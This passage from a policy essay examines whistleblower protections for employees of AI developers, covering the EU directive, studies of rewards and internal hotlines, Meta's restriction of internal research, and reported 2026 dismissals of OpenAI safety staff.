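The European Union already has broader protection. Its 2019 whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. It protects contractors, suppliers' staff, former workers and job applicants, along with colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation for someone else's report. People may go public if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report in time, or if the danger to the public is imminent. The AI Office has run an online channel for anonymous reports since November 2025. Each member state applies the directive through its own law, so an engineer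 in San Francisco could send the office a tip but probably couldn't use the directive to get her job back if she were fired for it.

The European rules also treat a failure to investigate differently. Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them, so an employee who reports that her company skipped a required evaluation is reporting a breach, even if she doesn't know what the evaluation would have found.

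### Evidence on rewards and internal channels

Employees expose a substantial share of corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) 7%. Among the employees whose names became known, 82% said that their employer had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties as a result.

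Financial rewards seem to encourage employees to report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who sues a company for defrauding the federal government can keep 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. These rewards are more often available in health care, where companies bill the government heavily. In one study, employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. The comparison is suggestive at best, because health care workers may just see more evidence of fraud. The study also could not count frauds that nobody exposed.

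*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), by Dey, Heese and Perez-Cavazos, studies appeals court decisions that changed whistleblowers' financial incentives under the False Claims Act in some parts of the country but not others. Stronger incentives led to more lawsuits. The Justice Department also investigated for longer and joined a larger share of the suits, and a larger share ended in settlements. If rewards had mainly attracted people with weak cases, both shares should have fallen.

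The state AI laws would support only small rewards. If California paid 15% to 30% of its $1 million maximum fine, an employee would receive $150,000 to $300,000, far less than the equity that Kokotajlo risked. The SEC's reward program pays only when penalties exceed $1 million. The European maximum could support much larger rewards. A developer with $10 billion in turnover could be fined 3% of it, or $300 million, and 15% of that fine is $45 million. But a large reward might lead an employee to wait for a violation to grow, or to go straight to the government without telling colleagues who could fix the model quickly.

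Internal channels depend less on fines. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stubben and Welch studied more than a million reports made through a hotline provider's systems at roughly a thousand listed American companies. Companies whose employees used the systems more had fewer lawsuits later. An increase in use of one standard deviation was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlements over three years.

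Well-run companies may get more reports because their employees trust them, so the hotlines themselves may not have prevented the lawsuits. Either way, a lack of reports through a developer's channel shouldn't reassure anybody. Under SB 53, the company's directors receive internal reports, but the company doesn't have to tell the state how many it received.

### Companies that tell fewer people

A company can protect itself from disclosures by limiting how many people know about a finding. If the developer in the opening example tells three people instead of 18, the chance that somebody reports a concealed finding falls from about 30% to 6%. That risk is just low enough for the developer to search, fix what it finds and keep quiet. If a reward raises each person's chance of reporting from 2% to 6%, the chance that at least one of the three reports is 17%, and the developer gives up searching.

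Facebook is the best-known example of a company reacting to an employee's disclosures. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager there, gave the SEC, Congress and the *Wall Street Journal* thousands of pages of internal documents, including research on how Instagram affected teenagers' mental health. Many employees outside the research teams had been able to read such material on the company's internal network.

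In October 2021 the *New York Times* reported that Facebook was making some internal discussion groups on platform safety and elections private, and had told staff the reason was leaks. Employees who didn't need access for their work would lose it. This is solid evidence that the company limited who could see these discussions, since the reason came from its own announcement.

The evidence about the research itself is more disputed. In September 2025 the *Washington Post* reported on documents that two current and two former employees of Meta, formerly Facebook, had given Congress. About six weeks after Haugen's disclosures, Meta had proposed new rules for research on sensitive topics such as children, politics and harassment. Researchers could involve lawyers, so that attorney-client privilege would cover their communications, or describe their findings more vaguely and avoid terms such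 as "illegal". The employees alleged that lawyers screened, edited and sometimes vetoed research on children's safety in virtual reality to give the company plausible deniability.

One of them, Jason Sattizahn, said his manager had ordered him to delete the record of an interview in which a German teenager described adults sexually propositioning his younger brother. Meta answered that privacy law requires it to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. It called the employees' account a false narrative built from a few examples. It also said that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies in its virtual reality division on social issues, including youth safety.

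Both accounts could be partly true. A company can approve 180 studies and veto the few that worry it most, and the total doesn't show which questions researchers stopped proposing. The proposed rules are fairly strong evidence that Haugen's disclosures changed how Meta wrote and shared research, but much weaker evidence that they caused Meta to do less research, because lawsuits and congressional hearings gave it the same incentive at the time.

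Meta had also stopped sensitive work before Haugen came forward, so her leak can't have been the cause. Court filings that Reuters reported in November 2025 allege that Meta ended a study in 2020 after finding that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed and anxious. Meta said it ended the study because the method was flawed.

Engineers need transcripts to repair their models, so a frontier developer would find it harder to stop research altogether than to restrict who may read the transcripts or move the work to contractors whom California's whistleblower laws don't protect.

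### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR's outside investigation, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager.

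OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures and broke the trust their work required. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct and several violations, but gave no details. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a company statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

Constantin writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) says that the suspected leak was of model designs, and that the dismissals followed the arrest of an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. A suspected leak and an alleged bugging give a company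 good reason to be strict about secrets.

The three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Korbak reported being told, though not in writing, that the reason for the dismissal was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and responded that "talking to METR was my job". Wang said OpenAI had accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

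In a joint letter published on October 8, they wrote that the company's internal and external communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety and left employees afraid to speak. They also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending METR's work or limiting its access.

The public evidence doesn't settle why OpenAI dismissed them. The claim about fear comes from three people in a dispute with their former employer, and nobody has published a survey of the remaining staff. The claim is plausible even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because colleagues who don't know which rule the three broke can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe. OpenAI could reduce that uncertainty by explaining the rule without publishing the secrets or the evidence.

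SB 53 might not have protected them even if their account is right. The law does not include outside evaluators, even those the developer invited, among the people to whom a covered employee may disclose a danger. They would have a better claim if they could show that OpenAI punished them for raising the same concerns with their managers. On October 29, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to say whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns.

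Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argues that AI companies alone decide, for now, what the public learns about their safety incidents. That is slightly too strong, since the public learned about the ignored emails from employees who had no permission to speak. But those employees took a risk that few people will take after watching colleagues lose their jobs. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, faces a similar complaint. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports that an engineer sued in California, saying xAI dismissed him after he repeatedly raised concerns about its chatbot.

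### Protecting a report that nobody looked

Most of these protections require an employee to identify a violation or a danger, so they work better for reporting a concealed finding than for reporting a decision not to investigate.

| Protection | Concealed finding | Decision not to look |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, report of a catastrophic danger | yes, for covered employees, if the danger is large enough | rarely, because the employee can't say what the search would have found |
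| California law, report of a violation | yes, for any employee, if the company owed the state a report | only if the company's own framework promised the search |
| Proposed federal act | yes, if it reveals a violation or a substantial danger | possibly, if the employee can point to a danger that the company left unexamined |
| EU directive | yes, if the AI Act required a report | yes, if the search was part of a required evaluation |
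| Reward paid as a share of the fine | yes, though small under the state maximums | only where the law fines the omission |

A legislature can protect employees who report a decision not to look for misbehavior by requiring developers to do a minimum amount of searching. Refusing a required search would then be a violation, and in California existing law would protect any employee who reported it. Without such a minimum, the law could protect anyone, including a contractor, who reports in good faith that a developer turned down, stopped or narrowed a search for misbehavior. This protection shouldn't depend on what the search would have found.

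This wider rule would produce many weak complaints. Companies refuse most research proposals for ordinary reasons, and an engineer whose project lost its funding may sincerely believe that it was vital. Officials should treat such a report as a reason to ask questions, not as proof that the company did wrong. It would help to let employees also report to evaluators already working inside the company, who can judge whether a search was worth its cost. The rule would still work only if someone had proposed the search, because engineers who have stopped proposing searches have no refusals to report.
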